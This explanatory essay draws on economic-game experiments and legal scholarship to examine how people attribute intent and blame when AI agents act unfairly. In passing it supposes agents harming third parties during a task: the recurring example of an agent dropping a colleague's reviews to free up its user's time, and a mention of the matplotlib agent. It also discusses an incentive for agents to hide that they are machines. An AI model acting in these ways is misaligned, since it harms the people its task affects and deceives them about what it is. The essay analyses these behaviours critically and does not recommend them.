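A false public accusation is harder to undo than misplaced trust. An agent that wrongly trusts an exploiter can stop cooperating once the record becomes clear. If it publicly accuses an honest partner, a later apology may not repair the damage, because other people have read the accusation and may repeat it.

The agent should therefore be surer of a bad motive before it accuses a partner publicly than before it stops cooperating. It should not accept every stated reason, just as it should not accept every claim that an action was a mistake. A reason deserves more trust if the partner recorded it before the dispute, applies it to others and sticks to it when doing so is inconvenient. If the agent cannot check any of this, it can ask the partner a question or work with a different one. Both options protect the agent from a partner acting in bad faith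 and do little harm to one acting in good faith.

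## Whether people read intent into a machine's unfair action

People also have to decide why an AI agent did something unwelcome. Suppose Ben hands his reviewing to an AI agent, and on Friday Ana again has no comments on her report. She could treat the agent like a colleague who had let her down or like a broken printer. She could also suspect that Ben is using the agent to get his free afternoon. An agent that works with people needs to predict these reactions, because its actions will sometimes leave them worse off than they expected.

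### Offers from coins and computers

The earliest evidence comes from ultimatum games in which no person chose the offer. *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995) found that responders accepted small offers more often from a random device than from another person.

*Fairness overrides reputation* describes a similar test using the small games in which the proposer has only two possible offers. In this test, 45 students rejected 8/2 less often when a coin flip decided between 8/2 and 5/5 than another group had when the proposer chose. But rejections of 8/2 still differed depending on whether the coin's other option was 5/5 or 10/0, though the evidence for this difference is weak. Because a coin has no motives to judge, the difference, if real, supports the earlier suggestion that the alternatives change what people consider a decent offer.

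In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey and colleagues (2003) scanned the brains of 19 participants as they responded to offers to split $10, ten from human partners and ten from a computer. The researchers had secretly fixed the human offers in advance so that the two sets were identical.

| Offer to the responder | Accepted from a person | Accepted from a computer |
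|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 100% |
| $2 | 53% | 84% |
| $1 | 39% | 66% |

Each figure for an unfair offer is based on only 38 decisions. The figures for the computer's offers follow from the published significance tests, whose results are consistent only with 6 rejections of the $2 offer and 13 of the $1 offer.

The anterior insula, a brain region linked to anger and disgust, was more active after unfair offers from people than after the same offers from a computer. It was also more active in participants who rejected more of the unfair offers from people. Sanfey and colleagues conclude that people reacted more emotionally to unfairness from a person. The region also responds to pain, hunger and thirst, so the scans alone can't show that participants were angry.

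Unlike a person, the computer had no apparent motive, and nobody received the money it kept. Participants may have accepted its low offers because they saw no ill will, or because rejecting them would have punished no one.

People are not always more lenient towards computers. *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* reports an experiment in which each offer also set the share of a third player, who had no say. Responders accepted 53 per cent of the computer's offers and 52 per cent of those made by people. When an offer was unfair only to the responder, the median acceptance rate was 29 per cent for computer offers and 33 per cent for human offers. The acceptance rate was clearly higher for computer offers only when the offer was unfair to the third player alone, at 67 per cent against 52.

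### Offers from AI systems

In recent experiments with more capable machines, the leniency has disappeared or reversed. Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025), in *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*, had people play 21 rounds of the ultimatum game. Participants rejected offers that put them at a disadvantage more often when they came from an AI than from a person, and felt worse about the AI's offers. They were also less likely to refuse an offer of more than half from an AI than from a person, perhaps because they felt less uneasy about taking money from a machine.

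In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, a study of 3,552 people, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) similarly found that proposers offered less and responders demanded more when ChatGPT decided on a partner's behalf.

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) found that people accepted low offers from an AI about as often as from another person. Their 78 participants divided 100 points with either another person or GPT-5.4. A player who refused an offer could make a counteroffer, but the delay reduced what both would receive. Participants accepted 85.3 per cent of opening offers below 50 points from people and 86.0 per cent of those from the AI. But when they were proposing, they offered people an average of 41.7 points and the AI 38.2.

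These results may be compatible. GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers, so Fu's experiment shows how people respond to mild unfairness, not to an offer of 10 or 20. In Borthakur's game, participants who thought the AI was learning had a reason to refuse low early offers, since refusing might bring better ones later. Sanfey's participants had less reason to do this. The change since 2003 might therefore be due to differences between the games as well as a belief that newer machines act with a purpose.

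### What people consider appropriate

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked participants to rate how socially appropriate each action was, rather than observing play. Participants earned a bonus if their answer to a randomly selected question matched the most common answer, so the ratings show what people think others consider appropriate.

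The first experiment used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other cannot refuse. In September 2025, 1,153 people in the UK rated all 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds. Half read that a person had made the division, and the other half read that the person had delegated it to a language model.

In the second experiment, in October 2025, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer in the ultimatum game. In one version both players were people, in another a model made the offer on behalf of one of them, and in the third a model responded to the offer on behalf of one of them.

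| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. The most appropriate division is more generous for a model than for a person. | No. It was an equal split for both. |
| 2. Divisions are less appropriate if a model makes them. | Yes |
| 3. This drop is larger for divisions that favour the divider. | Yes |
| 4. Rejecting a person's offer is less appropriate for a model than for a person. | No |
| 5. Rejecting a model's offer is more appropriate than rejecting a person's. | Yes, but mainly for generous offers |
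| 6. The drop predicted in hypothesis 4 is larger for low offers. | No |
| 7. The rise predicted in hypothesis 5 is larger for low offers. | No. It was larger for high offers. |

On a scale from −1 to 1, people rated the model 0.21 lower than the person for giving away £4. The gap was almost as large, 0.20, for an equal split. An equal split isn't exploitative, so much of the disapproval seems to be about letting a model decide at all.

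In the ultimatum game, people found it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than from a person. But they rated rejecting an offer of 8 out of 10 as 0.15 points more appropriate when it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that such a generous offer seems unfair to the person the model represents. People also accepted that a model could refuse an unfair offer on someone's behalf.

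The raters in the study were not asked whether the model intended anything, and they did not learn what the person had told it to do. Their disapproval of a low offer could therefore have been aimed at the model, the person who delegated the decision, or both.

### Judging people by intentions and machines by results

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo et al., 2021) compared how people judged the same event when a person caused it and when a machine did. People tended to judge humans more by their intentions and machines more by the outcome.

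This tendency can make people either harsher or more lenient towards a machine. People can excuse someone who meant well but caused harm by accident, and they would not excuse a machine this way if they looked only at the result. But they would also not give the machine the extra blame they give a person who chooses to harm someone. This leniency fits the results of Sanfey and colleagues, because a low offer looks selfish when a person chooses it.

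Later work supports the idea that machines get less blame for acts that would look selfish in a person. *AI-induced indifference* (2025) reports four experiments with 2,425 people in total. Participants blamed an AI less than a person for treating them unfairly. They were also less willing to pay to punish an unfair person in a later, unrelated decision if an AI, rather than a person, had treated them unfairly. This comparison alone can't show whether unfair treatment by the AI made people less willing to punish than usual or unfair treatment by a person made them more willing.

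*When AI is Fairer Than Humans* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,880 people on how self-interest affects judgements of fairness. Self-interest influenced these judgements less when an AI had made the decision. The researchers link this partly to the belief that an AI has less of a mind.

This evidence supports Hidalgo's finding only indirectly, because lower blame for an unfair result does not show how much an AI's intentions matter. A direct test would vary both what a language-model agent tried to do and what happened, as Cushman and colleagues did with dice, and compare people's responses to the agent with their responses to a person.

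### Whose intent people judge when a machine acts for someone

Most agents pass their gains on to the people they act for. If Ben's agent saves time by skipping Ana's report, Ben gets the free afternoon, so Ana may care more about his intentions than about the agent's.

A third group in Fu's experiment played against an AI whose earnings could go to another participant. This group accepted 97.6 per cent of the AI's unfair opening offers, compared with 86.0 per cent when nobody received the AI's earnings. Fu and colleagues suggest that responders did not want to hurt the person who might benefit. That person had not chosen the offer or instructed the AI. Responders might have less sympathy for someone who had told an agent to bargain selfishly.

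Some participants may instead have accepted low offers because they hoped to benefit themselves. The instructions said only that a participant's own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, not that another person's might.

If people are more lenient towards machines, a selfish person can profit by delegating to them. At Sanfey's acceptance rate of 53 per cent, a person who offers $2 out of $10 earns about $4.20 on average (0.53 × $8), less than the $5 from an equal split. If a computer made the same offer on that person's behalf and responders accepted it 84 per cent of the time, the average would be about $6.70, more than from an equal split. Dvorak and colleagues' results suggest that people may not be so lenient when a language model represents someone.

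To judge Ben, Ana would need to know what he told his agent. He may have asked it to review everything, in which case it failed. He may have asked it to save him as much time as possible, without considering whose reports it would drop. Or he may have told it to skip hers. She sees the same missing comments in each case, and he can say that the agent acted alone. The operator of the matplotlib agent made much the same claim, and outsiders could not check it.

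Ana can still learn something about the cause by comparing Ben's agent with others. If agents built on the same model often miss reports for other users too, the model is probably the cause. If only Ben's agent misses reports, and only hers, his instructions are the more likely cause.

### What an agent should expect after its own mistakes

People may give less weight to an agent's claim that it made a mistake than to the same claim from a person. If they judge machines mainly by results, good intentions will do little to excuse a bad result. They may also doubt that the agent has any intentions, or suspect that its developer trained it to apologise.

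The cause of the mistake may still matter to them, because it helps predict whether the mistake will happen again. Ben's agent could tell Ana that it had lost access to a folder, show her the error message and say whether it had regained access. She could check this without deciding whether a machine can have good intentions.

An agent should be careful about offering compensation when it is spending someone else's money or time. Niszczota and Antoniou's results suggest that people may disapprove if an agent compensates too generously for a mistake at its user's expense. Ben's agent should probably ask him before promising Ana a full day of his time.

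An agent should not count on leniency either. If people forgive a machine because they think it has no intentions, they may stop once they see evidence of a plan. If a log showed that Ben's agent had predicted Ana's loss and decided to save time anyway, its next failure would look less like a malfunction.

If people treat known machines more harshly, an agent can gain by hiding what it is. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) examines this incentive in a mathematical model. Simulated people copied successful strategies in the ultimatum game, while a minority of artificial agents rewarded fairness. The simulated people could change their offers and demands when they knew they were facing a machine. Under a wide range of conditions, the agents achieved the best outcome without deception. But in some cases the population learned to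 treat the agents fairly and one another selfishly.

An agent trained only on its partners' responses would also miss its effects on anyone else. *AI-induced indifference* suggests that unfair treatment by an AI makes people less willing to punish unfair people. If so, the resulting harm to others never appears in the agent's reward.

### Standards of conduct that do not depend on intent

Some legal scholars would avoid asking what a machine intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the fact that much of the law makes liability depend on a person's state of mind. Current AI agents, they argue, do not have intentions in the way that people do, so anyone who used one could escape liability. They propose two ways to prevent this:

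- The law can presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.
- The law can require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program, or a higher standard where one would apply to a human doing the same work.

The law already treats companies and other organisations in similar ways. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's actual states of mind mainly to protect their liberty and to avoid discouraging innocent or valuable acts. For example, a speaker who feared punishment for every honest mistake might say nothing. They argue that today's programs have no such liberty to protect and do not censor themselves out of fear.

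Under this proposal, responsibility always rests with people. If a language model invented crimes and attributed them to a real person, a court would ask whether the designers chose their training data carefully, tested the model and filtered harmful output, not whether the model acted with malice. If a user wrote the prompt to defame a public figure, the court would consider that user's intent. Ben could not lower his duty of care by replacing himself with an agent.

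In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) are more willing to treat an AI's conduct as intentional. They cite experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when the law should call such conduct intentional for a particular purpose. This does not require making the AI a legal person.

Ayres and Balkin's standards can be used to decide who should pay for Ana's loss, but not whether she, or an agent acting for her, should rely on Ben's agent next Friday. Asking whether the other side took reasonable care is useful, because carelessness can often be corrected. But an agent that takes care may still lack access to the files Ana needs reviewed, and a single complaint may be enough to make a careless agent improve.

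Presuming that an agent intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions is a poor way to predict its future behaviour, because the presumption doesn't distinguish an agent that obeys the audit rule from one that exploits its partner.

The argument about liberty does not give an agent a reason to ignore its partner's intent either. An agent that recognises slips avoids needless retaliation, whether its partner is a person or a program.

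Many unfair actions are also legal. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing agents to obey human laws, instead of only holding people responsible afterwards for what the agents do. Such an agent could not respond to a missed review by breaking into Ben's files. It would still have to choose among responses that are normally legal, such as asking him for an explanation, finding another reviewer or leaving his next report unread.
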